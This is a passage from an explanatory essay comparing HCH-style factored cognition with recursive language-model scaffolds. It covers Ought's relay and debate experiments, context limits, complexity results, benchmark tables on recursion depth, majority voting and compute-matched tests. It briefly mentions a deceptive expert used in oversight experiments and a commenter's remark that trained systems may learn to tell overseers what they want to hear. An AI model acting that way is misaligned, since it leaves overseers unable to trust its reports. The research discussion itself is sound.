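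In CodeQA, the best file to open next may depend on what the last one contained, so a developer can't plan the whole search in advance. The standard RLM won on CodeQA with all three of the strongest models. Roy and colleagues attribute its win with Llama-3.1-405B to reading the code in several passes and backtracking, which Lambda-RLM's menu doesn't allow.

Providing examples is a middle ground between the developer choosing the subquestions and the model choosing them, and examples too seem to help less when the model has to work out the steps as it goes. On DeepSearchQA, a test of open-ended research, DOLORES beat the best rival by only 0.3 to 1.2 points across the three models. On PhantomWiki, where the questions follow more regular patterns, it led by about 12 or 13 points with the two larger models.

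Both approaches can fail unnoticed during a run. When Roy and colleagues made Lambda-RLM treat every OOLONG question as a classification task, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 48.3% to 41.2%, and the program had no step for changing its plan. A model that chooses its own subquestions may not split the task at all. Lumer and colleagues found that their root agent sometimes answered directly, mostly on longer texts, where it was more likely to misclassify a counting task as a search.

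Ehrlich and Blackman accept that the case for fixed control may weaken as models get better at writing their own loops, and Lambda-RLM's mixed results with stronger models also suggest this. Ehrlich and Blackman propose that a future system could use fixed loops for most tasks and let the model write its own code for unusual ones. The model would then have to recognise which tasks are unusual, much as Hugh would have to notice that a contract defines "duty" in its own way.

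## Is a context window like the time limit on each person in HCH?

A question only needs to be split if one node can't do all the work. HCH limits each node's time. Each copy of Hugh has fifteen minutes in Ought's thought experiment and one day in cousin_it's. In a self-calling program, the context window seems to limit each node in a similar way, because a model has to delegate whatever doesn't fit.

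### Why limit a node at all?

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports on one of Ought's experiments. Its readers discussed why short pieces of work might be useful for alignment. One asked whether the aim was to have powerful AI systems that run too briefly to go wrong. Another replied that the main reason was data, as Ought had argued. People's short pieces of work are easy to record, so developers can compare a model's work with them, but nobody can collect many examples of ten years' work.

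Another commenter compared the ideal system to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so an observer can understand it by reading the official messages. The commenter added that training doesn't produce this by default, since real officials also learn to say what the boss wants to hear.

Limiting a node's text can also improve its performance, because models perform worse as their context fills, a problem called context rot. The OOLONG scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell steeply as the lists got longer. But this drop may overstate context rot, because a longer list also has more items to classify.

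Zhang and colleagues found better evidence when they gave RLM-27B chains of four tasks. The model nearly always solved these tasks separately, but finished only about half of the chains. They think context rot happens because an agent's growing history looks less and less like anything the model can handle reliably. A fresh call with a short question avoids this.

If Hugh gets thirty minutes instead of fifteen, he should do at least as well, since he can stop early. A time limit therefore makes him somewhat less capable, but it is worth accepting because short work is easier to record and check. A model, by contrast, may give a better answer when the text in its context window is limited to well below the window's full size.

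### Ninety seconds or ten minutes

Ought (2018) tested factored cognition with people before language models were good enough to replace them. In late 2018, it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants, using Mosaic, a web app that shows each person one question, which they can answer or split into subquestions for others. Six of the sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In every session but the last, people had a time limit, usually 90 seconds for each visit to a question.

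One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time, but hesitated to draw conclusions about factored cognition in general.

In another experiment that autumn, called Relay, people had longer turns and worked in a chain instead of a tree. The 103 volunteers were programmers, and the tasks were 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require writing a program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then someone who hadn't seen the earlier work took over. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The chains solved four of the 40.

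This 10% success rate is weak evidence against splitting up work. The players spent 48 hours in total, or only about seven turns per problem, and 15 of the problems never had a chain of more than five people. Some players might also have failed to solve their problem alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working.

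The individual failures are more informative. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never corrected one faulty line of code. The program was so large and complex that the mistake was hard to find in ten minutes. On another problem, the final answer was off by only a hundred-millionth.

One player later described opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. That player made the most progress when the notes included a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Such a job is much like a subquestion in HCH, although nobody had told the players to divide the work this way.

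A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so these experiments probably overstate the time lost in handing work to a fresh copy. The difficulty of finding the faulty line is more general. If finding a mistake requires understanding the whole program, a node that can take in only part of the program may miss the mistake however fast it reads.

### From minutes to characters

After the Mosaic sessions, Ought decided it was better to limit text than time. The 90-second limit had forced people to split up their work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the questions harder than necessary. Ought suggested letting each workspace take in and send out at most 400 characters, with no need to hurry. A text limit like this is much closer to a context window than a fifteen-minute time limit is.

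Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments with a limit of this kind. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters, much less than the whole review. Two experts who could read the whole review gave competing answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Each also got two competing answers, and another judge with the same limit chose between them.

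Ought had not yet shown that this method worked reliably. One tree grew to 42 subquestions and occupied 22 people for more than two months without producing an answer at the root. Ought later let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, so that more trees would finish.

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler test with film reviews. An expert who had read a review made a claim about it and built a small tree of supporting claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step of a tree, and Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

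Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The method judged about 65% of the 49 claims correctly with one level of evidence and about 69% with two. Ought chose the settings for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results, and with other settings, accuracy at two levels ranged from 55% to 67%. The experiment is modest evidence that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it doesn't show that the second level helped.

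Some mistakes came from the limit on text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it referred to them as "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review contained hints that they were older, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, but these were too spread out to fit into a short quotation. The judge never saw them, so more time wouldn't have helped.

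Ought's judges had a limit of 650 characters, or about 160 tokens at roughly four characters per token. GPT-5's context window is about 1,700 times as large, so the judges worked under a far stricter limit than any node in a recent program.

### What a small context can compute

An agent that summarises its work whenever its window fills up is much like a chain of relay players, because each stretch of work starts from the last one's notes. Yang and colleagues, who described the prover and verifier that call each other, proved how much such an agent can do compared with a recursive one.

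In this model, a node that makes a self-call waits for the reply, so at any moment one node is running and any nodes above it are waiting. Global space is the total length of these nodes' contexts, and local space is the length of the longest. If the root holds 3,000 tokens, its child 2,000 and the running grandchild 4,000, global space is 9,000 and local space is 4,000. Only local space has to fit in the language model's context window, because the scaffold can store the waiting contexts elsewhere.

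The theorems say what a model can solve when its local space is limited to *S* tokens, where *S* is at least the length of the input. As an illustration, let *S* be 40 and ignore constant factors, which the theorems leave open:

| Arrangement | Steps of computation | Working memory |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | Somewhere from 40 to 1,600 | About 40 symbols |
| Summarising, or recursion to a fixed depth | Up to about a trillion | About 40 symbols |
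| Recursion to any depth | Up to about a trillion | Up to about a trillion symbols |

A single chain of thought has to stop when its window is full, so it can do between roughly *S* and *S*² steps. An agent that summarises its work can continue for up to about 2*ˢ* steps, but everything it still needs has to fit in the summary. Recursion to a fixed depth can do exactly as much as summarising.

Deep recursion gets around the memory limit by recomputing old information instead of storing it, as weak HCH does in Hubinger's result about EXP. Suppose a computation uses a trillion memory cells, and a node needs to know what cell 512 contained after step 1,000,000. The node asks which cell the computer was working on just before that step. If it was a different cell, cell 512 didn't change, so the node asks what cell 512 contained one step earlier. The questions continue back to the start, where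 the contents are known from the input. Each node holds only the original input, a few short answers, and step and cell numbers of about 40 binary digits.

This saves local space but uses vastly more of other resources. The recursion can be as deep as the number of steps in the computation, so a trillion steps could mean a trillion waiting nodes. Nodes also keep asking questions that other nodes have already answered. The bound on the number of calls quadruples with each step, so even 20 steps could require about a trillion calls. Saving answers for reuse would avoid most of this repetition, but the nodes would need a shared store, which the basic model doesn't have.

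Yang and colleagues also proved that a more elaborate scaffold can't do fundamentally more than plain calls and returns under the same limits on local space and depth. In their experiment with Go on a 4×4 board, no node of the recursive model held more than 54 tokens, compared with up to 16,356 for chain of thought.

Their main caveat is that recursion doesn't shorten the text that a node has to read. The theorems assume that the whole input fits in the active context, so they don't apply directly to a text longer than the model's window, such as the 900-page contract. Recursion helps with such a text only if the model has some other way to find the passages it needs, such as the stored variable in an RLM.

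### The same classes in HCH

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) studies a similar question about HCH, again with a polynomial-time rule-follower in Hugh's place. Hubinger first proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. In that proof, each copy receives the computer's entire memory, carries out one step and passes the result to the next copy. The memory has to fit in a question, just as a relay player's notes have to be short enough to read. The tree can be extremely deep, but one worker with good notes could do the same work.

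*Weak HCH accesses EXP* replaced that strategy with one where copies ask about one memory cell at a time. This raised the result from PSPACE to EXP. If *S* can grow polynomially with the input, the last two rows of the table correspond to the same two classes, which Yang and colleagues say are widely believed to differ.

Hubinger's results are lower bounds on what HCH can do. Yang and colleagues also give upper bounds for a weak HCH of rule-followers in which every question and every copy's notes stay within a polynomial length. Such an HCH can solve only problems in EXP.

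Strong HCH reaches the larger class R by using references. In Hubinger's proof, the computer's memory is stored as a chain of pieces, each with references to its neighbours. A copy reads the current piece, applies one rule and passes on a reference to the result. The memory can grow without limit because no copy needs to read the rest of the chain.

These results describe ideal systems. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that no machine we could build can do an exponential amount of work, so an argument about the ideal tree may not apply to anything we could train. Another objected to treating a person as someone who follows a polynomial-time procedure: "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". For example, nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, although the problem is easy by the standards of complexity theory.

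The same goes for a context window. In the theorems, *S* can grow with the problem, but a real model's window has a fixed size. The results are most useful for showing which resource will run out first as problems get larger.

### Is one level of recursion enough?

In the November 2026 paper on length and training, Zhang and colleagues used RLMs of depth 1 and wrote that this setting is "equally as expressive as higher depth RLMs". Yang and colleagues had listed the original RLM among the shallow designs that can do no more than a summarising agent. These claims seem incompatible at first, and the difference in how the two groups count levels doesn't reconcile them. Yang and colleagues' formal definition gives a program with no self-calls a depth of 1, which adds one level to the count, but the depth is still fixed.

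Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a node's memory. A depth-1 RLM can put the ten-line transit program's `ask` function into its REPL and run `ask(question, 10)`. Every model call is then a plain one, as the depth limit requires, but the questions form a tree with ten levels below the top. Python stores the unfinished questions, which in a deeper RLM would be spread over many waiting nodes. With enough storage, the code can imitate a tree of any depth.

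Yang and colleagues would count those unfinished questions towards the root's local space, because their limit covers everything that one run of the scaffold stores, including text that never enters the model's context window. A REPL doesn't qualify as one of their outside tools, because those are fixed functions with no memory between uses. If an RLM holds 8.3 million tokens of documents in a variable, its local space is at least 8.3 million tokens, even if the model's window is 272,000.

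Both claims can therefore be true. A depth of 1 is enough if stored variables can grow without limit and don't count as local space, but if they do count, a fixed depth is a restriction. Anyone making a claim about what an RLM can do with a small window should state which assumption they are using.

"Expressive" also refers only to what some program could do, and a model may never write that program. Zhang and colleagues' model finished more chains of tasks after they trained it to launch fresh RLMs, so extra depth can be useful even if it isn't necessary.

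### Where the analogy breaks down

For a single plain model call, a context window works fairly well as a time limit. The model writes its reasoning into the same window as the question, so the call ends when the window is full. A long question leaves less room for reasoning, much as reading a long document would use up Hugh's fifteen minutes.

The analogy fails when a node can clear its window or work outside it. A summarising agent can run for days in one small window. The root of an RLM can write a loop that makes a thousand model calls while adding only a few lines to its own context. The window limits how much each of these nodes can consider at once, but not how much work it does in total.

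The window is also a very loose time limit. At 250 words a minute, Hugh could read about 3,750 words in fifteen minutes if he did nothing else. GPT-5's window holds roughly 200,000 words, enough for a whole book, and Hugh would need more than 13 hours to read that much. In this respect, a node with a large window is closer to cousin_it's version of HCH, which gives each person one day, than to Ought's. Such a node often doesn't need to delegate, and its written reasoning can be far too long to count as a short deliberation.

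Stored variables weaken the limit further, in the same way that references turn weak HCH into strong HCH. Hugh can hold a reference to a contract of any length, but he has only fifteen minutes to use it. An RLM's root can store the contract in a variable and return to it over many turns. But variables are less dependable than the references in Ought's stricter design, because the root's code can overwrite them by mistake.

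A developer who wants each node to do only a short piece of work therefore has to limit that work directly. Recursive Agent Optimization sets a maximum number of steps for each agent. Mosaic gave each question a time budget, and anyone who asked a subquestion could give it part of the remaining time. If a program split a budget of generated tokens and model calls this way, the root couldn't get around its own limit by launching many helpers.

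## How deep do the trees go, and does depth help?

HCH has no limit on depth, but most working systems stop after one level of self-calls. In theory, some questions need a deep tree if every node has a small context. Only a few experiments have tested whether real tasks need one.

### Counting the levels

Zhang and colleagues count an RLM's levels from 0. At depth 0 the root has a REPL but no model to call, at depth 1 it can call plain models, and from depth 2 it can also launch other RLMs. Gandhi and colleagues also count from 0. Yang and colleagues formally count from 1, although their introduction also uses "depth 1" for shallow recursion. The transit tree with 13 nodes therefore has a depth of 2 counting from 0, or 3 counting from 1. Depths below are counted from 0.

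Trees of the same depth can have different kinds of leaves. In an RLM, the leaves are plain model calls that can't run code, while in Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) they are full agents. Raising an RLM's depth limit from 1 to 2 therefore gives the root's children both a REPL and the ability to make calls, and either could explain a better score.

The stated depth of an RLM is also only a limit, so a run with a limit of 3 may never go below the first level. When the limit is 2 or more, the root chooses each time between a function that makes a plain call and one that launches another RLM. Its instructions describe launching an RLM as slower and more expensive, and recommend it for complex subtasks.

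### RLMs with limits from 0 to 3

Zhang and colleagues ran their main benchmarks at four depth limits. Scores are percentages, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model and limit | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
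| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 ($0.18) | 46.0 ($0.82) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.92) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 ($1.88) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
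| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 ($1.65) | 68.7 ($1.10) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

With GPT-5, the score on OOLONG-Pairs rises with each level of depth, and the runs at depth 3 cost little more than those at depth 1. On the other benchmarks, depth beyond the first level helps much less. The CodeQA score peaks at depth 2 and falls back to its depth 0 value. The OOLONG score gains two points between depths 1 and 3, which is one task out of 50.

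The rise on OOLONG-Pairs is the best evidence here that depth can help a model with no special training, but the benchmark has only 20 tasks. Raising one task's score from zero to perfect adds five points, so the 18-point rise from depth 1 to depth 3 is equivalent to fewer than four such improvements. It is also surprising that depth helps on this benchmark, since one round of classification is enough to solve it. Perhaps a child with a REPL classifies a batch better, for example because it can check that every question has a label. In that case the benefit would come from more capable children, and the extra levels might matter little.

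Qwen3-Coder usually did worse with deeper trees. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder makes much more often than GPT-5, even in runs that end with a correct answer. At depth 1 only the root writes code, but at depth 2 its children can too, and a child that doesn't recover from its errors returns a failed answer to its parent. This explanation is plausible, but they counted the errors in depth-1 runs and inferred what happened in deeper trees.

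Syntax errors also don't explain why Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 44.7 to 68.0 at depth 2. This gain offsets most of the losses on other benchmarks, so the average over all four falls only from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3. The kind of branching may explain why BrowseComp-Plus gained while others lost. A BrowseComp-Plus question depends on a few documents out of 1,000, so a failed child matters only if it had one of them. In OOLONG nearly every item counts, so any failed child can make the total wrong.

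### A reproduction with slower trees

In March 2026, Daren Wang published *Think, But Don't Overthink*, which tested RLMs at depths 1 and 2 with two open-weight models.

| Method | S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG, Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85 | 90 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 70 | 90 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

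The second level never raised a score, and it took much longer. On S-NIAH, which only requires finding one hidden item, DeepSeek needed 3.6 seconds alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one of these runs, DeepSeek was supposed to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text, but it answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which it knew from training.

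Wang ran each condition once on 20 samples, so the differences between depths 1 and 2 amount to only a few questions. DeepSeek's 15-point drop on S-NIAH is three questions, and Kimi K2's five-point difference on OOLONG is one. DeepSeek's full drop on S-NIAH, from 20 correct answers to 14, is harder to dismiss because a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. Wang's study is therefore fair evidence that an RLM can reduce accuracy on an easy search, but weak evidence about what the second level adds.

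According to Wang's appendix, DeepSeek scored zero on OOLONG because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, even though it had found the answers. The jump to 42.1 at depth 1 therefore doesn't show that recursion improved its reasoning. Kimi K2, which had a meaningful baseline, did much worse as an RLM. Formatting could also explain part of the losses at depth 2, because some runs returned lines of Python or a long essay instead of an answer.

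The increase in time is too large to be explained by a small sample, but it may depend on the software. DeepSeek's time on S-NIAH nearly quadrupled between depths 1 and 2, while its token use fell from about 25,200 to 20,100. Wang attributes the longest waits to loops that make calls one after another. A scaffold that runs independent calls in parallel would avoid some of this delay.

### How errors compound

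Deeper trees usually have more nodes, and each node is another chance for a mistake. Suppose each node above the leaves asks *b* questions and makes no mistakes, so a tree of depth *d* has *bᵈ* leaves. If each leaf is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the final answer needs every leaf to be right, then the final answer is right with probability *p* raised to the power *bᵈ*.

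Majority voting can reduce these errors. The scaffold runs each leaf three times and keeps the answer that at least two runs agree on. If the wrong runs all give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, a leaf now fails with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³. When *p* is 99%, this is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single run. Here are the chances that the whole tree is right when each node asks three questions:

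| Depth | Leaves | One run per leaf | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 91% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 27 | 76% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 243 | 9% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 59,049 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 56% |

Seven runs per leaf would raise the last figure to 98%. Voting takes little compute relative to the errors it prevents, but only if a single run is usually right. If a single run is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three runs is right only 35% of the time.

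The number of nodes matters more here than the number of levels. A root that cuts a document into 243 pieces and makes one call for each has 244 nodes and a depth of 1. A tree that reaches the same 243 pieces by repeated three-way splits has 364 nodes and a depth of 5. If every node errs 1% of the time, the wide tree is right about 9% of the time and the deep one about 3%. One wide split is therefore safer when the root can plan all the pieces in advance and combine all the replies. A deeper tree is useful when a node has to examine its question before it can split it, or when there are too many replies for one node to combine.

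The table's figures for voting are too optimistic if the runs tend to make the same mistakes. Copies of one model have the same training and receive the same question, so they differ only in their random choice of tokens. Suppose the model always gets the same 1% of questions wrong and always gets the rest right. A single run per leaf would still have a 1% error rate, but voting wouldn't reduce it. A tree with 243 randomly chosen leaf questions would be right 9% of the time, however many votes each leaf got.

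HCH has an extreme form of this problem. If Hugh asks his machine the same question three times, he gets three identical replies. To get different ones, he would have to reword the question or tell the copies to use different methods. A parent node that checks its children's work may also miss a mistake they share, because it runs on the same model and may make the same mistake.

### A million steps without an error

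*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that wrote out all the moves in one response had managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

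The system, called MAKER, makes separate model calls for each move. Each call gets the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns one move and the new position. The scaffold collects at least three answers for each move and accepts the first to lead every other by three votes. It then gives the new position to the calls for the next move.

If there are only two possible answers and the right one has probability *p*, it wins a race to lead by *k* votes with probability

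1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

If a single call fails once in 1,000 tries, about a thousand of the million steps would go wrong with *k* = 1. With *k* = 2, the failure rate per step falls to about one in a million, and the chance of a perfect run is 35%. With *k* = 3, the failure rate falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%. The necessary lead, *k*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

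Small steps are essential to this method. A call that made 10,000 moves, with the same error rate per move, would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts. Few attempts would match, so voting would take an impractical number of them. This is a good argument for small nodes in general, since voting works best when the answers have few places to differ.

MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. In two early test runs on 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times, but in the full task the first two votes were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which they took as signs that the model was confused.

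One step, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. The samples that Meyerson and colleagues print show why. In two wrong answers, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, and made the same illegal move. These counted as different answers only because one put the moved disk at the start of the list and the other at the end. The correct answer won and kept its lead when the researchers drew more samples, but the scoring rule had helped it by splitting the votes for one mistake.

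The experiment is strong evidence that voting can keep a very long computation correct. It is much weaker evidence about deep recursion, because MAKER has no tree of self-calls. An ordinary loop passes the position from one call to the next, as in Ought's relay experiment but with perfect notes. An HCH-style tree could also have solved the puzzle. To move 20 disks, a node would ask one copy to move the top 19 out of the way, move the largest disk itself, and ask another copy to put the 19 back on top. That tree would have a depth of 19 and one node for every move.

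MAKER also didn't have to find the decomposition, because its prompt includes the rules for solving the puzzle. The model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and makes the only other legal move in between. A short program could follow these rules without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, and leave the harder task of finding the plan to future work. Voting on the steps can't fix a bad plan. Voting is also harder to apply to a question like "What could go wrong with each design?", where two good answers would rarely match word for word.

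In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model chose the splits. A call proposes two simpler subproblems and a way to combine their answers, other calls vote on the proposals, and the procedure repeats on each subproblem down to a maximum depth of 5. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is closer to HCH because it is real recursion with splits chosen by the model. But the experiment varied only the number of votes and kept the depth limit fixed, so it doesn't show whether the deeper levels helped.

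### Why most trees stay shallow

Many of the tasks researchers use may need only one split. A longer list doesn't need a deeper tree, because a loop can send out every item at once. GPT-5's results on OOLONG fit this explanation, since its score hardly changed beyond depth 1. The agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained fit it too, since they built deep trees for crafting tasks but usually split long transcripts only once. A benchmark of long documents can therefore make deep recursion look useless when the tasks just don't need it.

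Another explanation is that few models have learned to recurse. Gandhi and colleagues wrote in their May 2026 RAO paper that good results beyond depth 1 had "proven elusive", citing Wang. The three earlier reinforcement-learning systems in their comparison all stopped at depth 1. Their own model could solve at least a few crafting tasks with some recursion before training, and training made it far better at this. RLM-27B needed examples from Zhang and colleagues before it delegated tasks well. Qwen3-Coder's trouble with deeper trees fits this explanation, since it wasn't trained as an RLM.

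*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) still described most training of delegation as limited to one level. Its method, SERA, builds on RAO. Before a child starts, its parent writes weighted criteria for success, and another run of the same model later scores the child against them. SERA also rewards each delegation in a successful tree according to the share of the tree's leaves under it. If six of ten leaves are under one child, the decision to launch that child earns 0.6. SERA beat earlier recursive agents by an average of 5.4 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another.

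Lyu and colleagues found that the reward for delegating helped mainly when subtasks depended on one another, which is when good splits are hardest to choose. But the reward doesn't discourage the useless strategy of passing a question on unchanged, because a root that gives its entire task to a single child has all the leaves under that child, so a success earns the full reward of 1. Most of SERA's gain came from learning to write better criteria, so its scores are not evidence that deeper trees are better.

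The third explanation is cost. OpenAI limited nesting in Codex because each agent might launch several more. The average RLM run with GPT-5 didn't grow this way, probably because the root seldom needed many children with children of their own. But on OOLONG at depth 2, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25, so a few runs must have cost many times the average. A company that pays for millions of runs has good reason to prevent these, even if most deep trees are cheap.

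Running branches in parallel saves time but not necessarily money. Gandhi and colleagues compared two agents on hard crafting tasks. On the tasks both solved, the recursive agent finished in 73 seconds, compared with 180 for the other, but took 694 steps, compared with 252.

These explanations call for different remedies. If a task needs only one split, raising the depth limit won't help. If the model hasn't learned to recurse, it needs training before a higher limit will help. If the problem is cost, a depth limit is a crude fix, because a root with one level of children can still launch thousands of them. Anthropic's cap of 1,000 agents per dynamic workflow limits cost more directly.

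## Does recursion beat one long chain of thought at equal compute?

Hugh can consult his copies without using up any resources, but a developer pays for every node in a tree. If a tree beats a single chain of thought only because it uses more computation, the developer might do just as well by running the chain for longer or running several chains. A fair test therefore matches compute by limiting both methods to the same amount of some resource.

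It is hard to choose which resource to hold equal. The options include tokens read and tokens written, which companies price differently, as well as elapsed time and training effort. These measures can favour different methods. On hard crafting tasks, for example, the recursive agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained took nearly three times as many steps as single agents but finished in less than half the time. Most of the experiments described so far matched none of these measures. Researchers usually let each system run until it finished and then, at best, reported the cost.

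### The same task as a chain and as a tree

Suppose a city asks for the running costs of eight bus routes, and the model needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each route. With one chain of thought, the model works through the routes in order and then writes a 200-token reply, so it writes 8,200 tokens in total. In a tree, the root writes eight subquestions of 100 tokens, eight copies each write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, and the root writes the same final reply. The total is 800 + 8,400 + 200 = 9,400 tokens, about 15% more.

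But the model also attends to every earlier token in its context each time it writes a new one. For the last token of the chain, that means about 8,400 earlier tokens. In the tree, no context is longer than 1,600 tokens, so total attention computation is much lower.

Now suppose that every route's cost depends on the same 10,000-token timetable. The chain reads the timetable once. In the tree, the root can pass on a reference to it, but all eight copies still have to read it.

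| | Chain | Tree | Chain with timetable | Tree with timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 8,200 | 9,400 | 8,200 | 9,400 |
| Tokens read as input | 200 | 2,400 | 10,200 | 82,400 |
| Look-backs while writing | 35 million | 6 million | 117 million | 90 million |
| Tokens written one after another | 8,200 | 2,050 | 8,200 | 2,050 |
| Price | 8.2¢ | 9.9¢ | 10.2¢ | 25.9¢ |

The prices are based on $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The input row counts the root's context again when the root resumes with the eight answers, and the fourth row assumes the copies run at the same time. The tree is about four times as fast in both versions, but with the timetable it costs two and a half times as much. Software can reduce this cost by processing a shared opening passage once and reusing the result for all the copies.

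By Yang and colleagues' formula, recursion divides the look-backs for each token by the ratio of global space to local space, compared with keeping all the unfinished work in one sequence. In the earlier example, with 9,000 tokens across the waiting and running nodes and 4,000 in the longest context, that ratio is 2.25. The formula assumes that the scaffold stores the model's internal record of each waiting context, so that a parent doesn't have to reread its context when its child returns. The saving matters little in short contexts, because the model does a large fixed amount of calculation for every token.

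### The same Go searches in two formats

The Go experiment by Yang and colleagues is one of the closest to a matched test, because the same small model learned the same searches in each format. The model had to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 board could force a win. An exact solver produced the training searches, which form AND/OR trees.

In the chain-of-thought format, the model writes the whole search in one transcript. In the recursive format, each position has its own node, which receives only "win" or "lose" for each position it queries. A third format, PENCIL, also uses one context, but deletes finished reasoning and keeps only the result. Each model had 3.18 million parameters and received 64,000 training updates.

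| Percentage correct | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of the search | 73.4 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| Every step, on longer searches than in training | 1.0 | 5.6 | 38.5 |
| Final answer | 96.9 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Final answer, reached by a valid search | 81.6 | 90.6 | 96.9 |

Recursion helps the model carry out the search correctly, especially when the search is long, but it makes little difference to how often the model names the right winner. There are only two possible answers and the board is tiny, so a model can often be right after a faulty search. Even completing 38.5% of the longer searches correctly requires high accuracy, because they averaged 316 nodes. If errors were independent, a model would need to get about 99.7% of nodes right.

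The first two rows need some caution, though, because the model predicted each token from the correct preceding text, so an early mistake couldn't affect later predictions. The last two rows come from searches that the models ran themselves, but on only 256 positions.

Both formats used the same model, positions and number of updates, but they did not write the same number of tokens. On the longer searches, the recursive format averaged 9,876 tokens and the chain 6,956. Recursion therefore won using 42% more tokens, although each node had far less earlier text in its context.

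Their other experiment used satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions, such as "Either Alice joins the project or Carol does not join". They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to try one choice, give the rest of the puzzle to a copy of itself, and try the opposite choice if the copy found no solution. The model solved 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which were harder than any it had trained on. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%.

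This is weaker evidence for recursion because the larger models only had a prompt, while the small one was trained on thousands of steps of worked solutions. A fairer comparison would be the same small model trained to write the same backtracking as a single chain of thought. Guessing scores 50% on these puzzles, so the result on the hard ones is only 14 points above chance.

### Why the gap grows on longer problems

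*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, the study of isolation by Yang and colleagues, compares an isolated model with a model that has the full view. Both learned to write the same solutions, so the number of tokens written is matched. When the solutions were within the 595-token limit used in training, both models were right at least 99.6% of the time. On solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times that limit, the isolated model scored 99.3% and the model with the full view scored 24.5%. On solutions more than five times the limit, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%. Some nodes in that last group had longer inputs than any node in training. Without those cases, the isolated model scored 85.0%.

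They explain the pattern with a theory of learning in which a model picks the simplest rule that fits its training data. If describing the true rule takes *k* bits and there are *n* training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error on new examples of the same kind is at most

(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

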